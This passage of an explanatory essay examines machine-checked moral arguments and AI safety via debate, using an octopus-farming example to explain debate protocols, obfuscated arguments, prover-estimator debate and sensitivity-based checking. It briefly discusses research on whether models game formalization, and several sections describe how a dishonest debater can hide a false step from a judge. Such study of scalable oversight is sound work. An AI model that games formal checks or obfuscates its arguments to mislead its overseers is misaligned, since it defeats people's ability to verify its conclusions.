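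The premises can't all be true unless the conclusion is, so the chance that they are all true can't be higher than the chance that the conclusion is. Suppose the member thinks "ban" has a 10% chance of being right and the two premises have a 90% chance of both being true. The proof shows that she has to change one of these numbers, but not which one. She may also be unable to say which premise is false, a problem that becomes important in debate.

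### Language models and missing premises

Language models can now do much of the formalization, at least in mathematics. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) reports that a model translated a standard topology textbook and fully proved all 806 results. Somebody still has to check that the formal statements match the book, even though mathematicians agree on what its terms mean. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) calls automating that check a fundamental challenge.

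For moral arguments, the model may also have to supply premises. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) gave 103 short arguments, many from bioethics, to two older models, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model. The models translated each argument into Isabelle/HOL. If the proof failed, they received the failed step and revised the argument, up to three times. The best combination of model and logic succeeded on 80 of the 103 arguments (77.67%).

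In one case, a patient severely confused by fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The argument is that his refusal isn't an autonomous decision, so the reason to treat him remains and you ought to treat him. When the first proof failed, GPT-4o added a premise. In one logic, the premise was roughly that you ought to treat when saving life is the main consideration and the reason against treatment no longer counts, which nearly restates the conclusion. In another logic, it was that promoting well-being takes precedence over a refusal that isn't autonomous.

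The success rate therefore measures how often the models found premises that complete a proof, whether or not those premises were plausible. Farjami and colleagues note that they didn't evaluate whether the repairs are the ones people would find most natural.

One safeguard is to separate translation from proof. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), which investigates whether models adjust their translations to get a proof, includes a two-stage setup. The model first writes the premises as axioms in Lean, along with the conclusion, and is instructed not to prove anything or predict the answer. It then has to prove the conclusion from those axioms. This makes it harder to choose convenient axioms. But the proof would fail for any argument with a missing premise, and Gewirth's argument was missing several.

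### How doubts about premises add up

Every added premise is another claim that could be false. If an argument has twenty independent premises and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is 0.95^20, or about 36%. For the whole set to be 95% likely, each premise would have to be about 99.7% likely.

Premises are independent if learning whether one is true doesn't change how likely the others are. Moral premises often aren't independent. If all twenty depend on the same view about suffering, they might be true or false together, and the chance that all are true would be 95%. At the other extreme, it might be that no two premises can be false together. The twenty 5% chances of error would then add up to 100%, and one premise would certainly be false. So if the committee knows only that each premise is 95% likely, the chance that all are true could be anything from 0 to 95%.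 It can get a better estimate by judging how likely each premise is if the earlier ones are true, then multiplying these probabilities. If each is 95%, the result is again 36%, without assuming independence.

The 36% is the chance that all the premises are true, but the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. If it has a 30% chance of being true when at least one premise is false, its overall probability is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.30, or about 55%.

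### Premises that are self-evident

Some philosophers think that certain moral premises deserve much more confidence than 95%. Robert Audi calls a truth self-evident if adequately understanding it is enough to justify believing it. A possible example is that promising to do something gives you some reason to do it. Audi allows that people may need to reflect before they adequately understand a self-evident truth, and that they may still not believe it. If all twenty premises were independent and 99.9% likely, the chance that they all hold would be 98%, and the proof would give the committee strong support for the verdict.

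Adequately understanding the premises may take as much work as the reflection the certificate was supposed to replace. The formal version of the premise in step 3 of the Gewirth proof makes everything possible good, but a reader has to work through the definitions of the logic to see this. In plain English, the premise sounds like harmless advice to seek what is good. The term "minor benefit" in the octopus argument may take similar work to understand. If the citizens took decades to decide which benefits are minor, the committee can't adequately understand premise 1 by reading it once.

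People also can't easily tell whether they have understood something well enough. The philosophy professor who wrote *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights* had found MacIntyre's objections to Gewirth convincing. In 2018 the professor read an article arguing that MacIntyre had attacked a position Gewirth didn't hold, then read Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* and concluded that its core argument was right. Other philosophers have studied the same argument and rejected it, and each side can say that the other hasn't understood it.

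A proof could still save the committee a lot of work. The citizens may have spent most of their 300 years on arguments that failed, and the committee only needs to understand the premises they kept. How much work the proof saves depends on whether those premises were mainly hard to find or hard to understand.

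## Debate between two AIs, with human judgement as an oracle

A committee that reads a long argument for banning octopus farming has to look for the weak premise itself. If a rival AI did the looking, the committee would only have to examine the premise it picked out. *AI safety via debate* turns this into a game between two AIs and gives theorems on how much the human judge still has to check.

### The rules of the game

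In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two AIs see a question and each chooses an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge picks the winner. The AIs train by playing against copies of themselves. After training, developers can use an AI's opening answer without holding the debate.

A debater wins by refuting any one of the opponent's statements and loses by switching to a new line of argument. This strict rule keeps debates short, and the theory assumes that debaters already use the best arguments available. The rule would be strange for people discussing a holiday, because they learn from each other as they talk.

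The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can settle this for a given setting, and they tested it in a very simple one. Two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels, which the programs took turns revealing. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, but the honest program won 88.9% of the debates. In those debates, the lying program had to name its false digit at the start. When it did not have to name one, and won if the judge picked any wrong digit, the honest program won 74.4%.

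### One path through the tree

Suppose Alice defends the claim that licensing octopus farms is permissible, and Bob attacks it. Alice gives an argument, Bob objects, and Alice replies. Each has two options at every turn, so there are eight possible debates. The table shows how the judge would decide each one, with 1 for "permissible" and 0 for "impermissible".

| Alice's argument | Bob's objection | Verdict after reply A | Verdict after reply B | Value of the row |
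|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming spares wild octopuses | Farmed octopuses eat wild fish | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Farming spares wild octopuses | Captivity distresses them | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Farms bring jobs | Other industries could bring jobs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Farms bring jobs | Captivity distresses them | 1 | 0 | 1 |

We can work out who should win by starting from the last move. Alice chooses the reply, so each row is worth the larger of its two verdicts. Bob chooses the objection, so each argument is worth the smaller of its two row values. That is 1 for the argument about sparing wild octopuses and 0 for the argument about jobs. Alice chooses the argument, so she picks the one about octopuses, and the whole tree is worth 1.

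If both play well, the judge might hear that farming spares wild octopuses, that farmed ones eat wild fish, and that the farms will use cannery waste. The judge decides for Alice after considering one of the eight endings. But the same three statements could come from a tree worth 0 if Bob had overlooked a better objection. The debate is evidence about the whole tree only because Bob was playing to win and could find his best move.

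Without Bob, Alice would have to hand over a complete strategy, with a reply to every possible objection. In this example, the strategy consists of one argument and two replies. In a debate with ten objections of 1,000 bits each, it would have to cover 2^10,000 sequences of objections. Bob makes this unnecessary by choosing the sequence he thinks she can't answer.

### Why debates reach PSPACE

The calculation from the table evaluates the formula ∃x ∀y ∃z H(q, x, y, z), with Alice choosing x and z and Bob choosing y. A longer debate adds more alternations. Every problem in PSPACE can be written as such a formula with polynomially many alternations, so a debate can decide it. Conversely, a computer can search all possible exchanges using little memory. Debates with optimal players and a polynomial-time judge therefore decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

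Debate can check a long computation if it uses little memory. Suppose a program runs for 10^18 steps but its memory always fits on one page, and Alice claims that it outputs "ban". The debaters can keep halving the dispute, as they can with a long argument, except that Alice states what was on the page at each midpoint. After about 60 rounds, the judge has only one step to check.

Irving and colleagues use the same method to count primes. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims seven:

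1. She says that four of them are below 8 and three are from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second range.
2. She says that one is from 8 to 11 and two are from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the second range again.
3. She says that one is 12 or 13 and one is 14 or 15. Bob disputes the last pair.
4. She says that 14 isn't prime but 15 is. The judge notes that 15 = 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

A debater who gives a false count has to make her numbers add up at every stage, so she can move the error but can't get rid of it. A debate over the number of primes below 2^200 takes 200 rounds. The judge's work is easy, but the debaters need to know the true counts, and the best method Irving and colleagues cite for computing them takes roughly 2^100 steps.

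They call their complexity results "analogies only" because they don't expect anyone to train an AI that can solve every problem in PSPACE. The halving method also requires every step to have a single correct result. If the steps involve chance, Alice could choose random outcomes that are plausible at each step but together lead to an absurd result.

### Human judgement as a black box

In the theorem, the judge H is an algorithm. Anyone can ask members of a parliamentary committee questions, but nobody can read their judgement as an algorithm. Complexity theorists call such a black box an oracle. A program can send an oracle a question and receive an answer in one step, but can't inspect how the answer was reached.

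*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats human judgement as an oracle O, which a program M can query as it runs. In the octopus case, M might collect the studies on octopus pain, have a person judge whether each has a clear flaw, and apply a rule to those without one. M^O(x) is M's output on input x when O answers its queries.

The theorem about debate and PSPACE relativizes, meaning it stays true if the debaters, the judge and the computation all have access to the same oracle. The proof doesn't depend on how H is computed. The judge only has to evaluate H at the end of one path, and can query the oracle if this requires human judgement.

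Shamir's proof that a single prover can also reach PSPACE does not relativize, because it rewrites the computation as polynomials and uses the sum-check protocol. Suppose a farm is acceptable if its octopuses have places to hide (x = 1) and die painlessly (y = 1). The proof replaces "x and y" with xy, "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), and "not x" with 1 − x. These formulas agree with ordinary logic when x and y are 0 or 1, but they can also be evaluated at other points, such as x = 10 and y = 4.

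The protocol depends on those other points. In the earlier sum-check example, the verifier ended by working out g(10,4) for itself. If a person's judgement replaces the formula, the verifier can ask about all four kinds of farm, but nobody can judge a farm where x is 10 and y is 4. The verifier could build a polynomial from the four answers, but with thirty yes-or-no features it would need about a billion answers.

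A cleverer proof can't remove this difficulty in general, because the theorem that one prover can reach PSPACE is false for some oracles, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note. Richard Chang and colleagues showed in 1994 that it fails with probability 1 for a random oracle.

Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 claim by the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team that results about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. This is reasonable for questions that depend on human judgement, but it doesn't apply to counting votes or running a fixed program, where the certificates described earlier work without an oracle. Even a result that relativizes may be useless if its other assumptions are unrealistic.

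### What one prover can still do

A debate needs two AIs of similar ability, at least one of which argues for the truth. Chen and colleagues doubt that we can count on this, so they look for protocols with a single prover that still work when the computation consults a person.

No such protocol can handle every computation efficiently. Chen and colleagues attribute this result to Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan (2025) and explain the idea behind it. Suppose a program asks a person 1,000 unrelated moral questions and outputs whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. A prover that lies about one answer changes the output. A verifier that asks the person ten of the questions has a 1% chance of finding the lie, and it must ask 500 to have a 50% chance. In a debate, the other AI would point to the false answer, and the verifier would ask only that question.

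This example is hard because every answer matters. Chen and colleagues' first exception is for ε-robust computations, whose output stays the same even if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The prover runs the computation, lists every question and answer, and commits to the list with a hash. It then proves, using methods like those for certificates of execution, that the listed answers lead to the claimed output. The verifier picks 2/ε random entries and asks the person those questions.

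If ε is 1%, the verifier asks 200 questions. A prover with a false output must have changed more than 1% of the answers, so the chance that all 200 answers are correct is less than 0.99^200, or about 13%. With 1,000 questions, that chance falls to about 1 in 23,000. This protocol is sound only against provers with limited computing power, because it relies on hashes. Another protocol is sound against any prover, but the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to d/ε, where d is the number of stages at which questions depend on earlier answers.

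The other exception is for an oracle whose answers are values of a low-degree polynomial and which answers at every point where that polynomial is defined. The prover turns its list of questions into one polynomial, G, and its list of answers into another, F. If the answers are right, F(u) equals the oracle's answer to G(u) for every u. If any answer is wrong, the two are equal for only a tiny share of the possible values of u. The verifier therefore picks u at random, asks the oracle the single question G(u), and compares the answer with F(u). This protocol, too, is sound only against limited provers.

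### Whether moral judgement fits the exceptions

Robustness is a property of the whole computation, so a program that combines people's judgements may be robust even if each person's judgement is erratic. For example, if 600 of 1,000 citizens favour licensing, they remain a majority after any 99 answers change. If ε is 9.9%, a verifier who questions about twenty citizens has a good chance of exposing a prover that claims a majority for a ban. But if the vote is 501 to 499, changing two answers can reverse the result. The definition of robustness covers every possible input, so the committee would have to know beforehand that the vote won't be close.

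An argument is much less robust to changed answers than a vote. Suppose a verdict follows only if a person accepts all 20 premises of an argument. One changed answer is 5% of the total and can overturn the verdict, so ε has to be less than 5%. The protocol then requires more than 40 questions, when the committee could just ask all 20.

Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Suppose 101 people judge each of the 20 premises, which gives 2,020 answers. Even if they all agree, a prover has to change only 51 answers, or 2.5%, to reverse the majority on one premise. The verifier would need about 80 spot checks. Asking more people doesn't help, because the prover can still change just over half the answers about a single premise, which is about 2.5% of the total. This redundancy can protect the verdict against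 scattered human mistakes, but the number of spot checks still grows with the number of premises the verdict depends on.

Reflection is probably even more fragile, since an early answer can determine which questions come later. Chen and colleagues' definition accounts for this by counting a computation as robust only if its output stays the same even when the changed answers lead to different questions. If every question depended on the one before, d would equal the total number of questions, and the protocol that is sound against any prover would save nothing.

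For the second exception, the main obstacle is again that people can't answer questions about a farm at (10,4). A mathematical model of a person could answer them, but the certificate would then be about the model's judgement. The degree of the polynomial is a smaller obstacle, because any rule that depends on n yes-or-no features agrees with a polynomial of degree at most n. For example, the rule about hiding places and painless deaths agrees with xy.

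There may still be moral questions where thousands of considerations each have a little weight and together clearly favour one side. Chen and colleagues leave the question of which realistic tasks are robust to future work. But when a moral conclusion depends on a few contested judgements, a single prover has little advantage over asking the person every question, and debate looks more promising.

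### How much the judge has to do

In the 2018 theorem, the honest debater may need unlimited computing power, as the count of primes shows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted a debate that an honest AI could afford, with very few questions to people. They call it doubly efficient, because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The basic protocol is short, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the paper, describes it:

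1. Alice writes out every step of running M, including her predictions of how O would answer each question.
2. Bob points to one step that he claims is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, and asks O at most one question.

If Alice is honest, no step is wrong and Bob can't win. If her output is false, at least one step is wrong, and Bob can find it by running M himself. Suppose M requires human answers to a million questions about octopuses. Alice and Bob predict the answers, and a person answers only the question in dispute.

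The judge can't read the whole transcript, so the protocol allows cross-examination. The judge looks up selected parts of the transcript, and the parties can question separate copies of each debater. If M takes T steps and its questions are l bits long, the honest debater needs time proportional to T log T and the judge needs time proportional to l log T, while the dishonest debater may have unlimited computing power. For a billion steps, log₂ T is about 30.

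People don't always give the same answer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider an oracle that answers "yes" with some probability. Alice must predict this probability for each question. She and Bob then draw the answer at random in a way that neither can control. Each picks a number between 0 and 1, and the answer is "yes" if the fractional part of their sum is at most Alice's probability. If Alice claims that 75% of people would find a flaw in a study and Bob objects, the judge asks many people and compares the results with her figure.

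Alice could still cheat by shifting every probability very slightly, since shifts of about 1/T can add up over T steps to a large change in the output. The theorem therefore requires M to be K-Lipschitz, which means roughly that if no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the output changes by less than K × δ. A verdict that needs twenty separate acceptances has a K of about 20, because small drops in the chance of each acceptance add up.

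The number of human answers then grows like K² and doesn't depend on the length of the computation. But the constant factor can be large. With the published protocol's figures, the judge needs about 20 million answers to one disputed question even when K is about 1. The version of the proof that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked in Lean has different constants, and a practical protocol could probably accept a weaker guarantee. When K is near √T, the protocol doesn't reduce the number of human answers needed.

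The table compares the protocols by how many questions people have to answer.

| Protocol | Questions for people | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| One prover, robust computation | about 2/ε, or roughly d/ε to guard against any prover | the output survives changes to a fraction ε of the answers |
| One prover, low-degree oracle | 1 | the oracle answers at every point of the polynomial |
| Debate, fixed answers | at most 1 | an honest debater who can run M and predict O |
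| Debate, varying answers | grows like K² | the same, and M is K-Lipschitz |

*Debate is efficient with your time* instead counts the bits of the input and transcript that a judge has to look at, a measure it calls debate query complexity. Suppose a circuit with m gates decides the question. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads log₂ m bits to learn which gate Bob means, then one bit for the gate's value and two for its inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, the total is 23 bits.

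If the judge would have to run a long calculation on the transcript, Alice can write out that calculation in the same way, and Bob can point to an error in it. This gives the paper's main theorem, that the problems for which the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits, where n is the length of the input, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. That class is PSPACE with a polynomially long string of advice that depends only on n.

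No debate can do much better. After each bit, the judge has two possible places to look next, so a judge who reads ℓ bits can reach fewer than 2^ℓ places over all possible debates. If the answer can depend on any of a million input bits, ℓ must be at least 20. The paper gives around 20 as the number needed for an input of that length, however hard the problem is, but its upper bound is that low only if the judge's circuit is about as small as the input. For a circuit with 10^12 gates, the bound is 43.

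These numbers aren't estimates of how much text a person would need. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge whose circuit everyone knows. If the disputed step is a moral question for a person to answer, she has to read the whole question, which could be a page long. The paper leaves open how such questions would change the total.

### What the winner of a debate has shown

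When the conditions of these theorems hold, an honest debater can win by defending the true value of M^O(x). In the octopus case, the committee would learn that a particular program, given particular facts and consulting particular people's judgement, outputs "ban". Somebody still has to choose the program. If another country's judges have different views about animals, they are a different oracle, and the same program could correctly output "license" for them. The theorems do not establish whether either group judges rightly.

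Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover cases where nobody supplies the answer or the argument in advance. Alice proposes a plan with a step-by-step justification, M checks the justification by asking O about each step, and Bob may dispute any step. If Alice wins, her plan has a justification that people would accept after checking all of it. The opposite plan may have an equally acceptable justification, as on the NP reading of "permissible", so the committee would need to set up the question to make a rival justification count against her.

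They say the result covers any problem whose solutions people could verify by "extremely extensive human reflection", which is close to what a committee would want for the citizens' 300 years of discussion. But the reflection has to consist of steps that the oracle can judge, and the judge has to be able to put those steps to the oracle. An expert can say today whether a study of octopus nerves has a clear flaw, but nobody can ask citizen 417 what she would think after two centuries of discussion. Alice would have to break those two centuries into questions that living people could read and judge.

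*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a reason to think that an AI's reasoning can, in principle, be put in a form that people can judge. Human judgement and an AI's reasoning are both computations, and on a standard assumption about computers, either can simulate the other with only a polynomial slowdown. But that slowdown can still be enormous. If an AI reaches its verdict in a million steps and the version that people can judge takes the square of that number, Alice, the AI defending the verdict, has to write out a trillion steps. She could try to save work by arguing in the AI's own steps and expanding only the one that Bob, the opposing AI, disputes. This fails if the argument is obfuscated, so that Bob knows some step is false but can't tell which.

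## Arguments whose flaws are too hard to find

Obfuscated arguments don't contradict the theorem about the 2018 game, because the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. The arguments appeared when people, whose computing power is limited, played the game.

### Debates about icebergs and train tracks

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people argued about physics problems before judges who knew less physics. To qualify, a judge had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. Early on, dishonest debaters could evade questions, or use ambiguous words and choose a meaning later. The researchers responded by making debaters state explicit claims and letting them cross-examine each other.

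Even under the new rules, a dishonest debater could break a false answer into many plausible claims, only a few of which were wrong, and neither side could tell which. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they were studying, including ones about icebergs and a circular train track.

They show how it works with a puzzle in logic, which we can adapt to octopuses. Suppose Alice defends the false claim that the octopuses on a certain farm are not in distress. Neither debater knows whether their level of a stress hormone fell last month. Alice makes two claims:

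1. The hormone level fell.
2. If it fell, the octopuses are not in distress.

In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So the second claim is false if the level fell, and the first is false if it didn't. Bob knows the octopuses are in distress, so he knows that exactly one claim is false, but he can only guess which.

Alice can then split each claim again. To defend the first, she picks another unsettled question, such as whether the farm changed its feed. She claims that if the feed changed, the level fell, and also that if this "if" statement is true, the level fell. If the level didn't fall, exactly one of these claims is false, and which one depends on the feed. After twenty rounds, Alice has about a million claims, exactly one of which is false, and Bob still has no idea which one.

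The judge can't rule against Alice whenever Bob insists that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long argument that is correct. Two honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped already had around thirty claims with less than half of the argument written out. On the final claims, the debaters' largest disagreement was between about 100% and 96% confidence. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim.

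Some obfuscated arguments are easier to spot. A standard test shows that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, isn't prime, but the test doesn't find a factor. A dishonest debater could claim that the number has no prime factor below some X and none above it. Anyone who could reliably tell which claim was false could factor the number, which nobody knows how to do. But an honest debater could explain to the judge that failing to find an error means little when errors are this hard to find. Barnes and Christiano saw no similar sign in the physics arguments that errors would be hard to find.

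They conclude that if the debaters have only polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which have a written proof that a randomized verifier can check in polynomial time. Alice could then write out her whole argument for the verifier, and the debate would add little. An expert's knowledge often doesn't fit into such a proof. A vet who has treated hundreds of octopuses may be right to be 90% confident that one is in pain, but unable to justify this step by step to a layperson.

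How often this would happen in practice is uncertain. A reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws in the physics arguments and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Irving has since written that later experiments had too little statistical power to detect the problem. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among what debate still needs.

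*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that Bob test whether Alice could know what she claims. If she says that a large number has no factors in some range, Bob can multiply two primes and ask her to factor the result. If she can't, she probably couldn't have known about the first number either. The post presents this as a possible approach that works in some cases and fails in others. To test a moral claim this way, Bob would need a similar moral question to which he secretly knew the answer, and it isn't clear where he would get one.

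### Giving probabilities instead of finding the error

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed rules under which Bob doesn't have to find the error. He only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. The game goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes". A random draw with that probability earns Alice a small reward if it matches her answer.
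2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few smaller ones.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A random draw from these probabilities settles the smaller claims, and the protocol works out what they imply for the current one. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
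5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and steps 2 to 4 repeat. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the random draw.

Suppose Alice makes ten claims, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a claim and says this is too low, she gains 0.1 if the claim is true, because Bob's estimate was too low by that amount, and loses 0.9 if it is false, because his estimate was too high by that amount. Her average gain from the obfuscation is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

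Even if Alice is honest and her conclusion is true, Bob may give it only a 50% chance. If he gives her supporting claims high probabilities in the next round, he contradicts his 50%, because those claims imply the conclusion, and she gains from the inconsistency. If he lowers their probabilities to match his 50%, at least one is too low, and she can pursue that claim until a person judges it.

This works less well if the conclusion depends on every claim. If Alice needs twenty premises and all are true, Bob can give each a 95% chance of being true and claim that no two can be false together. His 5% doubts then add up to 100%, which implies that her argument is certain to fail, even though each of his estimates is off by only five percentage points.

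*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this weakness with a number ρ (rho). A step of an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, however the errors are coordinated. For the twenty premises, ρ is 20. The 2026 version corrects a mistake in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability with conditional probabilities.

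The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that Alice's gain from exposing Bob outweighs her earlier losses. An honest Alice who can answer all the claims in a stable argument with d rounds earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average. With five rounds, this minimum is about 1/4,000 if ρ is 4, but 1/64,000,000 if ρ is 20. The larger ρ is, the harder it is to notice during training that honesty is rewarded.

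The theorem doesn't require stability when Alice is dishonest. Some Bob with not much more computing power than Alice can always keep her average reward low. An unstable argument therefore loses whether it is true or false. The designers accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones.

The guarantee holds on average over many questions but not for each one, and the right strategy for Bob depends on Alice's. The bound on Bob's computing power grows like 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each step. This is about a billion for ten claims and 10^18 for twenty, so the theorem is useful only if Alice splits her argument into steps of a few claims each.

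Alice also has to know the answers to her own claims. Irving points out that without this condition, she could make almost anything look stable by rewriting it with polynomials, as certificates of execution do, so that there is always plenty of independent evidence. Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts.

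### Checking a claim at random

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, replace Bob's probabilities with a random check. Their protocol handles the same kind of argument and is simpler:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits her claim into q smaller claims and says which of them are true. A rule that everyone accepted beforehand must turn these answers into her original answer, or she loses.
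3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the result is above an agreed limit, she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
5. After d rounds, a person judges the claim that is left.

Suppose we should believe a claim if most of 99 published studies support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim really lacks a majority, at most 49 studies support it, so Alice has lied about at least 17. If Bob checks one of her 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance of finding a lie, or about one in four. If Alice says that only 50 studies support the claim, a single lie could have created the majority, and Bob would have a one in fifty chance of finding it. With a limit of, say, 4 on the sensitivity, he can reject this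 argument without reading any of the studies.

The calculation in step 3 gives the fractional block sensitivity of the conclusion. A block is a set of answers that would reverse the conclusion if all of them were wrong. Bob gives the claims weights t₁, t₂, …, t_q, none of them negative, so that the weights in every block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

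ρ = min (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q), where the weights in each block sum to 1 or more.

With 66 supporting studies, every block contains at least 17 of them, so Bob can give each a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 supporting studies, one study can be a block by itself, so each needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a step is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ.

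If Bob picks claims in proportion to these weights, the chance of catching a lie has a known lower bound. When Alice's answer to the original question is wrong, her wrong answers to the smaller claims must include a block, since correcting them all would reverse her conclusion. Bob picks one of these wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend it, and the same reasoning applies in the next round. After d rounds, the chance that she is still defending a wrong answer, or has already lost, is at least 1/ρ^d.

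One debate may therefore have only a small chance of exposing her, so the debaters have to repeat it. About ρ^d debates give at least a 63% chance of catching a lie, and 4.6 times as many give 99%. Bob never has to know which claims are false, so obfuscation doesn't help Alice. An honest Alice who has a sufficiently stable argument wins every time. Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one holds for each question separately, and neither side's best strategy depends on what the other does.

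Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if human judgement is a black box. Suppose every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ. A checker that asks only a few questions will rarely look at some of the final claims, and reversing a certain set of those claims would reverse the verdict. To be right with probability 1 − ε, the checker needs at least (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d answers, which is 0.8 × ρ^d for 90% reliability. This holds even if the checker can read the whole argument and has an honest Bob to help.

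The bound counts both the answers people give and the answers Bob predicts. If he can reliably predict what a person would say about the final claims, he can run most of the trials privately and bring only a failed one to the committee. The bound also assumes that all the final questions are different. If a thousand branches of an argument end in the same question about suffering, one answer is enough for all of them.

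### Deductive and cumulative moral arguments

Li and colleagues don't apply their measure to ethics, so the figures for moral arguments here are new calculations using their formula. The table shows how much work a five-round debate takes for different kinds of argument, if every round has the same form.

| What the conclusion needs | ρ | Chance of catching a lie in one round | Debates needed, ρ⁵ |
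|---|---|---|---|
| All of 20 premises | 20 | 5% | 3,200,000 |
| All of 3 premises | 3 | 33% | 243 |
| A majority of sources, when two-thirds support it | 4 | 25% | 1,024 |
| Any 15 of 20 considerations, when all 20 support it | 3.3 | 30% | about 410 |

If a committee member takes ten minutes to judge each final claim, 1,024 debates take about 170 hours, which a committee could manage in a few weeks. The 3.2 million debates in the first row would take more than 250 working years. The argument in that row has the same number of final claims (20⁵), so random checks save nothing over reading all of them. An argument that cites 99 sources in each of five rounds has about 9.5 billion final claims, but the committee needs only about a thousand debates.

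Peter Singer's 1972 argument about famine is deductive. He argues that suffering and death from lack of food are bad, that we ought to prevent bad things if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, and that we can do this by giving to relief. The conclusion that we ought to give needs all three premises, so ρ is 3. Deductions in moral philosophy often have about three main premises. Checking them takes a lot of work only if each premise needs a long defence, as in a record of 1,000 citizens arguing for 300 years.

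The case that octopuses can suffer is cumulative. In 2021, Jonathan Birch and colleagues reviewed the evidence for the British government using eight criteria, such as whether an animal has pain receptors. Suppose Alice says that octopuses meet seven of the eight, and the committee requires five. Three of her seven answers would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion, so ρ is 7/3, or about 2.3. If the committee required seven, one wrong answer would reverse it and ρ would be 7, although the evidence would be the same.

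An argument can combine the two forms. Even overwhelming evidence that octopuses suffer supports a ban only together with a moral premise about suffering, which the evidence doesn't make any more secure. A philosopher who tests a moral principle on 50 imaginary cases and gets the right result each time seems to have a cumulative case for it, but that case can be fragile. If the principle is supposed to always hold, one wrong result would refute it, so ρ is 50. If it is only supposed to hold in most cases, 25 of the results would have to be wrong, so ρ is 2.

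Extra arguments don't necessarily make flaws easier to find. Suppose Alice has three separate deductions for a ban, each with 20 premises and each sufficient on its own. Three false premises, one in each deduction, would defeat her whole case. Checking one of the 60 premises at random has a 3/60 chance of finding a false one, the same 5% as with a single deduction. To lower ρ, Alice needs an argument that still holds without a sizeable share of its premises.

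She can't get one just by declaring that a conclusion follows if most of its premises are true. The protocol requires a rule that gives the right answer whenever the smaller answers are right, and people have to be able to see that it does. If only most of the steps in Singer's argument are true, they give its conclusion no support. In ethics, people may also disagree about how much each consideration counts, and the debate can't start until they have settled on a rule.

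Obfuscation seems less of a threat to the arguments philosophers discuss. Many of Gewirth's critics can name the step they reject, and someone who can't decide which of Parfit's claims about populations is false has only a few to examine. The threat is greater when a machine's verdict depends on thousands of judgements, because Bob may be sure that the verdict is wrong without knowing which judgement to doubt.

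### Whether debaters can learn what the judge accepts

All these theorems describe debaters who already know how to argue before a given judge. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) say they think this leaves out the most important part, which is how debaters learn to do so. They also reject the idea that an AI's advantage over people is mainly computational power. They argue that if computers can simulate each other with only a polynomial slowdown, even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest instances of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. When an AI such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve such a problem, it has probably learned which instances occur in nature.

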